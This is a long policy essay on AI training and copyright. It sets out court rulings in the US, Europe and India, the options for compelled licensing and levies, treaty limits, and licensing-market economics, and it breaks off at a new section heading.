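# Should governments compel AI companies to license copyrighted works? The arguments and the precedents from news and music

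## What AI companies copy and what copyright law says about it

Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, images, sound and code. People outside the AI companies made most of that material, and much of it is still in copyright. Some large owners have signed contracts for its use. Others have sued, and *Status of all 51 copyright lawsuits v. AI* (2025), from the litigation-tracking site ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists 51 cases. Governments in several countries are considering making AI companies negotiate with owners, or pay them, even where the two sides cannot agree. Whether governments should do this depends first on what the companies copy and how much of that copying the law already forbids.

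### Where the copies are made

A language model is a large set of numbers and a program that uses them to predict text. Training adjusts those numbers by running the model on examples. A US appeal judge, Montgomery-Reeves (2026), explained in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that a program given enough inputs paired with outputs learns which outputs suit which inputs. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is the text that comes next.

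Copying can happen at four points. The first is when the company collects its material. Programs called crawlers download web pages in bulk. Companies have also bought and scanned printed books, and some have taken books from pirate sites. A website can post a file named robots.txt asking crawlers to stay away, but obeying it is voluntary. Sookman reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that in December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, held that ignoring such a file does not violate the US statute against breaking digital locks.

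The company then stores the collection, breaks it into short fragments and trains the model on them. The finished model can retain some passages and reproduce them word for word, which engineers call memorisation, but it does not store the whole collection.

The third point is retrieval, also called grounding. When a user asks a question, the system fetches current documents and adds their text to the question, and the model writes an answer from both. The last point is the output, meaning the answer, which may repeat somebody's wording.

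Training and retrieval leave copyright owners in very different bargaining positions. A model is trained only on documents published before its cut-off date. Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, a law firm's analysis, reports that an Indian court recorded the cut-off dates of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o as April 2022 and April 2024. Companies keep training new models, but a company that already holds a copy of a novel can reuse it without going back to the novelist. Retrieval requires a continual supply of new works, because an assistant needs this morning's articles to answer questions about this morning's news. A newspaper that can block retrieval therefore has something to sell every day, while the owner of a book that went into a training collection years ago has little left to withhold and must rely on the law.

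### What an owner can forbid, and who the owner is

Copyright lets the owner of a work forbid others to copy it, distribute copies, communicate it to the public or adapt it. It protects expression but not facts or ideas, so a rival newspaper may report what an exclusive story revealed in its own words. An AI answer that restates an article's facts in new sentences may therefore take nothing the publisher owns, even if the publisher loses a reader as a result. Copying the article into a training collection, however, takes the whole text, including its wording.

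The owner, or rightsholder, is often not the person who made the work. Thomson Reuters, for example, owns the summaries of legal points that its editors write for its Westlaw database. The Indian news agency ANI had to prove its ownership when it sued OpenAI. *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, a page by the law firm CMS, describes how OpenAI disputed ANI's claim to be the first owner of its interviews. ANI responded with employment and professional contracts and with affidavits in which the authors affirmed that ANI owned their work, and the judge provisionally accepted this. In a case like that, if a law made AI companies pay rightsholders, the money would go to the agency, and the journalist would receive some only if a contract or a further rule required it.

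### Three kinds of exception

Every copyright system allows some copying without permission. They differ in how they decide which.

In the United States, judges decide case by case whether copying is fair use, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The first factor includes whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose rather than substituting for the original. The first and fourth factors have mattered most in the AI cases, as Ohio State University Libraries note in a guide to the litigation. A company can't know in advance how a judge will weigh the factors. The US Copyright Office concluded in May 2025 that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training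 Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

The European Union instead has a specific rule in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone, including a business, copy works for text and data mining (computer analysis) unless the owner has opted out. On paper, this gives a European publisher's opt-out a legal force that Judge Stein denied to robots.txt under the American digital-locks statute. In practice the opt-out works badly, for reasons listed in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, on the publisher's copyright blog. No standard machine-readable format exists, developers struggle to detect the many signals that owners use, and studies suggest that many crawlers ignore them. Blocking can also shut out legitimate uses such as search indexing. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as a valid opt-out. Even a successful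 opt-out earns the owner nothing, because Article 4 offers only a choice between exclusion and unpaid use.

India and the United Kingdom have fair dealing, under which a use must fit a purpose listed in the country's statute, such as research, criticism or reporting current events, and must also be fair. In principle this is narrower than fair use, because a judge cannot add a purpose to the list. Britain has a separate exception for computer analysis, section 29A of its copyright act, but it covers only non-commercial research. The British government consulted on replacing it and at first favoured a broad exception with an opt-out, similar to the European one. DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026) describes the report ministers published on 18 March 2026, which abandoned that option, endorsed no other, and took no position on whether training infringes copyright under existing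 law.

### Rulings in the United States

According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the critical question in the American cases is whether models promote new expression with a distinct purpose or substitute for the works they were trained on. Two federal judges in California answered it in the same week of June 2025, and each ruled for the AI company on training, but for different reasons.

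On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) welcomed the ruling as nuanced. Anthropic then settled with the authors, for $1.5 billion according to the trade outlet PYMNTS, so no appeal court will review the ruling. Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. But Chhabria thought that training without permission would usually not be fair use, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals, an argument Alsup had rejected. The authors suing Meta had not brought evidence of such flooding. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" and lists no immediate appeal of the fair use decision.

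The two judges did agree that losing the chance to sell training licences does not count as harm to the authors' market. They considered that argument circular, because an owner can always say that it would have liked to charge for the use in dispute. Their position matters a good deal to anyone who hopes that copyright alone will produce payment. The trial court in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the third of the main cases, had, by contrast, given some weight to a potential market for AI training data, according to Ohio State University Libraries.

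The first appeal ruling also came in *ROSS*. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. Its drafters used thousands of Westlaw's summaries, called headnotes, to frame the questions. The finished product showed users only passages from opinions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. The Third Circuit, one of the regional federal appeal courts, still held on 29 September 2026 that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS had used the material for a highly similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw. The finding of infringement covers 2,243 headnotes.

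Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for a rightsholders' group, argues that it matters for generative AI too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The opinion gives reasons for caution about extending it to generative AI, because ROSS's system was not generative and Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A general chatbot is also a less obvious substitute for most of the books it was trained on than ROSS was for Westlaw. Still, the ruling weakens the common defence that training must be fair whenever the product's output contains none of the owner's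 text.

The largest pending case is in New York, where The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Stein. Both companies and a group of five news organisations asked him on 4 September 2026 to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers count 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counts 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, or about one in 830,000. These figures could both be right, since the publishers are counting input and OpenAI is counting output. OpenAI's count also leaves out close paraphrase. The federal government has sided with OpenAI on the law, arguing in a filing that constraining model development through a misreading of fair use would hold back creative and scientific progress (United States, 2026). *OpenAI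 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were still waiting for a decision on 2 November.

In a second open case, music publishers are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) describes the company's argument that training on lyrics is fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear in answers. At a hearing in October, the judge seemed receptive to the argument about training, Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

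In February 2026, lawyers at Morrison Foerster saw a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative (*AI trends for 2026 copyright litigation*). That still seems to describe the trial courts fairly, but it concerns only one of the four fair use factors. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) found that the overall question of fair use was still unsettled as of 5 November.

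### Munich and London

Two European courts have decided whether a trained model contains copies. GEMA is a German collecting society, a body that licenses many owners' works together and shares out the money. It represents songwriters and music publishers, and it sued OpenAI over lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced in response to ordinary requests. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, holding that a model that has memorised lyrics contains a reproduction of them and that the text-and-data-mining exception does not cover that reproduction.

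The High Court in London had reached a different result on 4 November 2025. Getty Images, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial. On the remaining copyright claim, the judge held that the model was not an infringing copy because it stored none of the images. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA could show that the model in its case reproduced lyrics almost word for word. The London judgment leaves open whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright. In March 2026, DLA Piper expected any appeal to be many months away.

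### What the Delhi order decided

On 24 July 2026, in *ANI v. OpenAI*, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused an interim injunction, an order that would have restrained OpenAI until trial. The suit continues, and he recorded that his observations would have no bearing on its final outcome. Some reports got the ruling wrong, such as Rediff's *Delhi High Court Rules In Favour Of AI Development* (2026), which said the court had dismissed ANI's lawsuit.

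Even if provisional, this is the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright, as *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) points out. Bansal first found in ANI's favour that storing its articles during training required either permission or an exception, because Indian law counts even brief electronic storage of a text as reproduction. He then found an exception in section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which allows fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". He reasoned that OpenAI's use was private because the public had no access to the stored works, and that nothing in the clause ruled out a commercial purpose. In his view, research was also not limited to humans.

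ANI lost on the remaining issue, fairness, mainly because it produced no evidence that its subscriptions or market share had fallen. The judge also thought that ChatGPT's summaries, which link back to ANI's site, did not replace its news service, and he found that language models have large public benefits.

Intepat notes that the factual basis was thin. All of ANI's examples concerned articles published after the models were trained, so they could not prove that OpenAI had trained on ANI's work. Bansal reached the fair dealing question only because OpenAI admitted to storing ANI's works at least temporarily. The claim about outputs also failed. Answers about events after the training cut-off had probably come from retrieval, so they could not show memorisation, and they were not similar enough to ANI's wording to infringe on their own.

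In weighing the injunction, the judge noted that ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers but had not, and that OpenAI had since blocked ANI's site from its own systems. He also took ANI's October 2024 offer of a licence for $7.5 million as a sign that money could repair any harm. An owner who names a price before suing may therefore find it harder to get an injunction.

Several questions remain for trial or for other cases:

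- whether OpenAI's models have memorised ANI's articles;
- whether retrieval-based answers can infringe as a category, which ANI had not pleaded;
- whether the same defence would cover works from pirate sites or from behind a paywall;
- whether ANI owns each of the individual works.

ANI has appealed, and on 15 September the High Court asked OpenAI to respond. Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026) reports ANI's argument that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not fair use. The argument has some merit, because a reading of "private use" that covers a company training a commercial product for millions of customers comes close to the open-ended American fair use standard.

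### Why the default rule matters

These rulings affect payment because they determine what each side gets if no deal is made (its outside option). A company that may copy without permission can refuse any price and keep copying. It might still pay for things the exception does not provide, such as access to a paywalled archive or a steady feed of new articles for retrieval, but it has little reason to pay for the right to train.

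If the law instead requires permission, the problem is the number of owners. A company must find the owner of every work in a collection of millions and agree terms with each, and any of them may refuse. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Bansal thought developing a language model would be "economically unviable" on those terms. He was giving a reason to refuse an injunction and had no detailed study of costs. If a thousand publishers each asked what ANI asked, the total would be $7.5 billion, not counting payments to novelists or photographers, though publishers might accept less and a company could leave out works it did not want. An Indian government committee had already proposed avoiding both problems with a licence that every developer would receive and have to pay for.

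For now, neither rule is firmly established in the United States, so AI companies and copyright owners there negotiate based on their chances in court. A company that might lose has a reason to pay owners to avoid a lawsuit. If Judge Stein finds that training on news is fair use and the appeals courts agree, companies will lose most of their reason to pay for training, and publishers will be left selling access and retrieval.

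## The different ways a government can compel payment

A government that does not want to leave payment to the courts has five main ways to change what each side gets if they do not reach a deal. People call several of them "compulsory licensing", which is confusing because some compel the AI company, some compel the owner, and two involve no license.

### The five instruments

A duty to bargain requires a company to negotiate payment with copyright owners. If the talks fail, an arbitrator sets the price, under some laws by choosing one of two final offers. Australia passed the best-known example, the News Media Bargaining Code, in 2021. According to the Australian Treasury's *Parliament passes News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021), the government aimed to correct an imbalance of bargaining power between digital platforms and news businesses. An owner who does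 not want to sell can decline to negotiate, but the duty does not change the owner's existing right under copyright to refuse use of the work. If the courts hold that training is fair use, a bargaining duty might still get the owner some money but could not stop the training.

A levy with offset is a charge that a company can reduce by signing deals with copyright owners. Suppose a company owes $30 million, and every dollar it spends on deals cancels $1.50 of the charge. It can either pay the state $30 million or pay publishers $20 million and owe the state nothing. Australia's News Bargaining Incentive, in force since 27 August 2026 according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*, gives this rate of credit for deals with larger publishers, provided the company signs with at least eight news businesses. *Australia passes law to levy tech giants* (2026), from the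 tax research body IBFD, distinguishes this tax-like incentive from a direct order to pay a specified amount for news. The charge does not give the company permission to copy anything, and a publisher may turn down every offer.

Under an extended collective licence, a collecting society for one kind of work, such as photographs, agrees a licence with a user. The law then extends that licence to owners of such works who never joined the society, usually with a right to opt out. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026) explains that the society must first represent a substantial number of owners. *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, by the American digital rights group Public Knowledge, distinguishes an extended licence from a compulsory one because the two sides negotiate the price and the government only supervises. The AI company can also decline the licence, so this instrument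 mostly compels owners who never joined and adds no obligation for the company beyond ordinary copyright law.

A statutory licence gives every user permission by law, at a rate that a public authority sets. The owner keeps only a remuneration right, which is a right to be paid for a use but not to forbid it. Neither side can negotiate the rate, though the user may choose not to use the works. An Indian government committee proposed a scheme of this type for AI training. Under mandatory collective management, by contrast, owners must act through a society but, as Wolters Kluwer notes, the society can still refuse a licence.

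The last instrument is a levy with no licence attached. AI companies pay into a fund that distributes the money to creators, and copyright law does not change. The nearest existing example is the private-copying levy, which some countries add to the price of blank discs and phones. Gervais and Finlay point out that it is not really a licence, but countries with such a levy generally also permit the copying that it compensates. Without that permission, a novelist could still sue an AI company that had paid the levy.

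That is a poor bargain for the company, so a company that offers money for a fund will probably want legal protection in return. Jacqueline So (2026), in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse*, reported such an offer in Australia in July, when Anthropic was pushing for the legal right to train its model there. In October, News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' association, published a joint letter to the Australian prime minister opposing reported plans for a "safe harbor", or immunity from suit, for developers that paid into a pool. A fund that grants immunity in return for payment works as a statutory licence.

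| Instrument | Who may still refuse | Who sets the price | Who receives the money | If the company stops using the works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to bargain | The owner, wherever copyright requires permission; the company must negotiate | The two sides, or an arbitrator if they fail | Owners who bargain | It owes nothing further |
| Levy with offset | The owner may refuse any deal; the company may too, but then pays the levy | Parliament sets the charge; the two sides price each deal | Owners with deals, and others through a distribution scheme | It still owes the levy |
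| Extended collective licence | The owner, by opting out; the society; the company | The society and the company | The society's members, and non-members if it can find them | It can let the licence lapse |
| Statutory licence | No owner; the company only by not using the works | A public authority | Owners, usually through a collecting society | It normally owes nothing for the future |
| Levy into a fund, no licence | The owner may refuse permission; the company may not refuse to pay | Parliament | Whoever qualifies under the fund's rules | It still owes the levy |

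A company stops using a newspaper's articles for retrieval when it stops fetching them, but it may leave the newspaper out of its next training collection and still sell a model that it trained on the paper last year. A law on training therefore has to settle whether the company pays once, for the copying, or for as long as it earns money from the model.

### Compelling the company or compelling the owner

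A duty to bargain requires the AI company to negotiate but lets the copyright owner refuse a licence, whereas a statutory licence removes that right to refuse and binds both sides to a price. Someone who wants AI companies compelled to pay can therefore consistently oppose compulsory licensing, and many do. For example, Michaelia Cash, Australia's shadow attorney general, attacked a government plan to relax the need for permission and also suggested making AI companies negotiate with all rights holders, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

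The veto matters even to owners who would be happy to sell. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry groups, argues that owners can negotiate a fair market price only because they can refuse a bad one. This argument is right for an owner whose work a developer badly wants. If an archive is worth $10 million to a developer and its owner would accept $2 million, a veto lets the owner hold out for a price in between, while a public authority might set a rate close to $2 million. The argument is less convincing for the owner of a few hundred photographs, because a developer would hardly miss them. That owner's veto is worth almost nothing in money, and a fixed rate or a collective deal could easily pay more.

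Copyright owners' groups disagree about extended and compulsory licences. Screenrights (2025), an Australian collecting society, supports an extended collective licence for AI because it would give smaller owners better access to licensing. Such a licence would also bring work to collecting societies. In the United States, the Copyright Office found little support for compulsory or extended licences, and Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) reports that stakeholders generally preferred to choose when, how and to whom they license. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office releases long-awaited report on generative AI training*, the Office thought compulsory licences significantly reduce owners' rights and are suitable only where the market has clearly failed.

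Australia's government has moved between these positions. In October 2025 the Attorney-General's Department ruled out a copyright exception that would let developers train without permission or payment, and said it would examine paid collective licensing. AIIA (2025), a technology industry association, lists the three options in the department's consultation paper as voluntary licensing, a compulsory statutory licence and an extended collective licence. In July 2026 the prime minister promised artists control over the use and price of their work. A statutory licence can't give them that control, and an extended licence gives it only to artists who opt out and bargain for themselves.

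In September a senator tabled confidential consultation documents with two further proposals. One was a form of extended collective licence. Under the other, a company that had signed deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian work that its owner had not "digitally protected". This is a little like a levy with offset, since deals with some owners discharge a wider obligation. But a deal under the news levy reduces a tax, while a deal here would remove the veto of owners who had not signed it. The proposal, as Information Age describes it, does not guarantee those owners any payment. By December a parliamentary committee had backed payment for creators, but Karnika Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, thought the hard question was still unanswered. Her title separates who gets paid from who gets asked, and a statutory licence deals only with who gets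 paid.

### Four difficult cases

A novelist might refuse to license her work at any price, perhaps because she objects to machines writing fiction. Assuming that training requires permission, she can still say no under a duty to bargain or either kind of levy. An extended collective licence protects her only if she hears about it and opts out in time. Spain's government published a draft in November 2024 that gave developers ten working days to stop using a work after such an opt-out. According to Wolters Kluwer, the draft did not specify how this would apply to models already on the market, and removing one book's contribution from a trained model is very difficult without retraining it. The government withdrew the draft after two months, following strong opposition from authors' organisations. Under Australia's requirement of digital protection, the novelist could mark her own website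 but not a pirated copy of her book on someone else's. Under a statutory licence, she would be paid but could not prevent the use.

A duty to bargain does not help a photographer whom nobody can trace, because the company has no one to bargain with. A careful company would have to leave his pictures out. A levy does not help either, because it gives the company no permission to use the pictures, and the fund's managers would find him no more easily than the company could. An extended collective licence or a statutory licence would make the use lawful, but someone would still have to find the photographer to pay him. Under European Union rules, a collecting society that has searched for an owner without success can treat the money as undistributable after three years, and its members then decide what to do with it.

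For a start-up with no revenue, the main problem may be getting access to works rather than paying for them. Bargaining duties and levies tend to cover only large companies; Australia's news levy applies above A$250 million of yearly digital advertising revenue. A start-up wouldn't have to pay, but it would still need permission from every owner, and no owner would have to respond. An extended licence would help if the collecting society offered a tariff the start-up could afford. A statutory licence would suit the start-up best, because it would give it the right to use the same works as Google, and if the royalty were a percentage of revenue, the start-up would owe nothing until it had some.

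If the fee were one dollar per work, a start-up training on ten million works would owe $10 million before it had a customer. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben, cited by Wolters Kluwer, has warned that upfront payment puts the cost at the wrong stage and could impede innovation. A royalty on revenue is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer may never earn anything while other firms make money from its model, so the royalty misses most of the value unless those firms owe it too. Public Knowledge worries that licensing costs will keep small developers out of the market, and wants statutory protection for universities, nonprofits and open-source projects. The Australian proposal to exempt companies that had signed enough deals would put small developers at a further disadvantage, because only a company rich enough to sign those deals could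 train on everything else.

Finally, an AI company might stop using a country's newspapers rather than pay for them. Meta did something similar on social media when it blocked news for Canadian users and announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals with Australian publishers, as The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy* (2026) recounts. A duty to bargain cannot secure payment in this case because it applies only while the company uses the works, and the same is normally true of extended and statutory licences. A levy owed regardless of what the company uses would still apply, and the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* presents the new levy as a fix for this loophole.

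Australia's revised law does not yet cover chatbots. It excludes search services that solely or primarily use large language models, but covers ordinary search engines that use such models to summarise results, according to a summary by the law firm JWS, *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026). The charge also applies only to advertising revenue, so a company that earned all its revenue from subscriptions would owe nothing even without the exclusion.

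It is debatable whether dropping the newspapers is a failure. If the payment is a price for copying, a company that stops copying should stop paying, and the law is right to let it leave. If the payment is meant to keep newsrooms open, the company's departure defeats that purpose, and a levy is the natural remedy. But such a levy is a tax on technology companies to support journalism, and its supporters have to defend it as one, because copyright gives no reason to charge a company for works it does not use.

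### International limits on removing the veto

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires its members to give authors an exclusive right to authorise copying. Article 9(2) permits exceptions only if they pass a three-step test. They must cover "certain special cases", not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted the same rules, so one government can bring a WTO complaint against another for breaking them.

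Statutory licences are easier to create for music because Berne expressly lets countries put conditions on the rights to broadcast works and to record songs, provided that authors receive equitable remuneration. Several well-known statutory licences rest on those clauses. The clauses don't mention training a model, so a statutory licence for training would have to pass the three-step test. Wolters Kluwer applies each step to such a licence.

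A licence covering nearly every work that a computer can read seems too broad to count as a special case, since a WTO panel has required exceptions to be clearly defined and narrow in scope. But exceptions for private copying also affect enormous numbers of works and have survived, so a licence might qualify if its permitted purpose is carefully drafted.

Senftleben holds that the normal exploitation step concerns the individual work. One novel among millions in a training collection would probably earn its owner very little, so a compulsory licence limited to copying for training may pass. This step seems likely to get harder to pass as more owners sell training licences, because a compulsory scheme would then displace those sales. It is also harder to pass if the licence covers answers that reproduce the works and compete with them. But a licence that excludes those answers would not protect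 a developer from a claim like GEMA's over memorised lyrics.

Payment helps most with the third step. Senftleben accepts that even a broad exception may pass if the compensation is adequate and owners can still opt out. A statutory licence with no opt-out fails the second condition, and Wolters Kluwer doubts that any amount of money makes up for losing the power to refuse objectionable uses. Legislators may find that a licence narrow enough to pass is too narrow to be much use to developers. An opt-out would ease this problem, but it would let the owners of the most valuable works leave.

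Opt-outs face an objection under the Berne Convention's ban on formalities. Article 5(2) provides that enjoying and exercising an author's rights "shall not be subject to any formality", such as registration. If a photographer must enter her pictures in a registry or attach a digital marker before she can forbid training, she arguably has to complete a formality to keep a right that the treaty gives her automatically. The News/Media Alliance letter does not cite Article 5(2), but it makes a related practical complaint that registries are burdensome and technical signals unworkable. Defenders of opt-outs can answer that copyright does not depend on the marker, which only lets the owner escape one limited exception. They can also point to the Nordic countries, which have run extended collective licences with opt-outs for decades. Their case is stronger when opting out takes one letter to a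 collecting society than when it means marking every copy of every work.

The ban also does not cover works in their country of origin, where Berne leaves protection to domestic law. Australia could impose a registry on Australian novelists without breaching Article 5(2), but not on American ones, which would be an odd result for a government that wants to protect its own artists.

A fund with no licence attached avoids both problems because it takes no right away, but it may raise trade or constitutional ones. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that a fund reserved for Australians would breach the promise of equal treatment in Australia's free trade agreement with the United States. Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) reports that a former head of Australia's competition regulator warned of a constitutional challenge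 to the government's proposals and called for licensing negotiations or court intervention.

A country that loses at the WTO faces pressure to change its law, but the WTO can't strike the law down. In 2000 a panel ruled that an American exemption failed the three-step test. The exemption allowed many bars and shops to play broadcast music without paying. The United States kept it and later paid $3.3 million, covering three years, into a fund for European music societies.

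## Whether the voluntary market fails

Supporters of compulsion usually argue that the market for AI licences has failed, meaning that buyers and sellers left to themselves will miss deals that would benefit them and the public. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, argues that owners will ask too much, AI companies will offer too little, and nobody can negotiate separate contracts for everything on the internet. The argument has four premises:

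1. Finding and contracting with millions of owners costs more than most of their works are worth to an AI company.
2. An AI company can do without any one small owner, so small owners get little or nothing.
3. When companies use works without paying, people make fewer new ones.
4. A government scheme would do better than the market, even after its own costs and mistakes.

### The cost of finding owners

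Suppose a photograph is worth ten cents to a developer and its owner would accept five. If finding the owner and negotiating a contract takes $50 worth of somebody's time, the sale won't happen, even though both sides would benefit from it. For ten million such photographs, finding the owners and negotiating with them would cost the developer $500 million, and the pictures would be worth $1 million.

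According to a 2010 study of digitisation that Peukert cites, about 13% of in-copyright books in the European Union were orphan works, meaning that nobody could identify or find the owner. The share was as high as 95% for newspapers from the early twentieth century. Clearing the rights could cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising the work. Songs have also become harder to clear, because the number of songwriters and publishers per track has tripled in sixty years.

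These figures probably overstate the problem for AI companies. Old newspapers are an extreme case, while much of what a developer wants is recent and comes from publishers with a website and a legal department. A developer can also leave out works it can't clear, such as the orphan books, and might lose little by doing so, since Peukert reports that extra data improves a model by less and less. But he also argues that the works a company can clear are not a representative sample. If it signs only with a few large owners, its model will do worse on subjects their works don't cover. Language models answer questions about copyrighted books better when those books were in the training data, which is some evidence that such gaps matter. Nobody has measured, though, how much worse a model would be without the works whose owners can't be traced.

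Technology can also reduce the cost of clearing rights without compulsion. YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with recordings that owners have registered, and lets each owner block a match or earn money from it. By 2021 it had processed hundreds of millions of claims, and owners chose to earn money in more than 90% of them. For AI, the Really Simple Licensing (RSL) standard, launched in September 2025, lets a website state its terms in a form that crawlers can read. Its co-founder Doug Leeds told Digiday that it was impossible to telephone every owner and draft every contract at scale, but that a blanket licence from a collective was possible. WAN-IFRA (2026), the world association of news publishers, quotes a colleague of his offering AI companies one deal in place of 100,000.

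Neither system covers owners who never register or join. That is a good argument for extending collective licences to them by law, but not for fixing the price of a licence from The New York Times, because any AI company can find that publisher.

### Who has a deal, and for how much

Most licensing contracts are confidential, and the known prices come mainly from press reports. In May 2024 The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's products. News Corp has since signed with Meta for up to $50 million a year, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026). The article also covers OpenAI's agreements with India's two largest newspaper groups, which the trade press values at around $5 million a year for the publisher of The Times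 of India and $3 million for the Indian Express Group. Peukert put the total value of deals with news, science and book publishers at $300 million or more by September 2025.

The market has kept growing since then. Digiday's *Publishers cautiously count AI licensing as notable revenue amid programmatic strain* reported that deals signed with Meta in December 2025 had started to produce "meaningful" revenue for some publishers in early 2026. On 30 November, Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that Condé Nast, which owns Vogue and The New Yorker, had also signed a multi-year deal with Meta.

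The largest known payment is a settlement in which Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but many were duplicates, and a book qualified only if its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office in time. The payment settles claims over past copying and gives Anthropic no permission to train on the books in future. It is a poor guide to the price of a licence, because Judge Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use. Anthropic was paying to avoid a trial over piracy, where damages could have been many times larger.

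Small copyright owners are mostly missing from the voluntary licensing market. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) divides the market into three tiers. Well-known publishers have contracts with AI companies, others sell through intermediaries such as TollBit and Cloudflare, and local papers, minority-language outlets and individual creators are effectively absent. An adviser to the news industry told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI appeared to be signing one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signed a handful more.

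That pattern alone does not show that the market has failed, because an AI company may be declining to buy works that would add almost nothing to its product. Suppose a thousand cookery sites are together worth $10 million to a developer, but each is worth only $100 once it has the other 999. If the sites bargain separately, they can get at most $100,000 between them. If they bargain together, they can ask for up to $10 million. Neither figure is obviously the correct price. Weak bargaining power moves money from the sites to the developer, but the recipes still get used. It therefore supports compulsory licensing on grounds of fairness, but on economic grounds only if low payments also reduce the supply of new work.

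The cookery sites could solve their problem by forming a collective, as Denmark's publishers have tried to do. Their collective, DPCMO, represents almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets they display, though it still disagrees with Google about the final price. DPCMO's chief executive told the Reuters Institute that many technology companies had declined voluntary mediation or arbitration. OpenAI has not signed an agreement, and in February 2026 DPCMO announced a lawsuit against it. This is the best evidence that the imbalance persists even when small sellers organise. But OpenAI may think that it does not need a licence to train, in which case the obstacle is the unsettled law, and a judgment in the publishers' favour could remove it.

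Google has an additional advantage because publishers depend on it for readers and, in some cases, fees. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) reported that Google was asking publishers in a pilot programme for AI article summaries to grant it broad rights over their content, possibly including training. It also said that publishers who stay out will eventually lose the annual fee Google pays them for appearing in Google News, because Google plans to end that scheme. The report cited The Information, which relied on one unnamed source. A Google spokesperson said the pilot expanded the company's partnerships to explore how AI can engage audiences. If the report is right, a publisher that refuses is worse off than before the offer, and Google may get training rights for little more than it already pays. Digiday summarised a Google executive's evidence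 to the UK parliament as putting payment for training "off the table", though not payment for every AI use.

A government can respond to this without setting a price. Until recently, a publisher that kept its articles out of Google's AI summaries also risked its place in ordinary search results. In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let news sites opt out of AI features for British users (Chan, 2026, *Google forced to allow news sites to opt out of AI scraping*). The aim, according to *Artificial intelligence* (Cousins, 2026), is to give publishers more control and a stronger bargaining position. The order leaves a publisher better off if it refuses a deal, but the two sides still have to negotiate payment. It won't do much for a publisher whose articles Google can easily do without.

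### Whether unpaid use reduces new work

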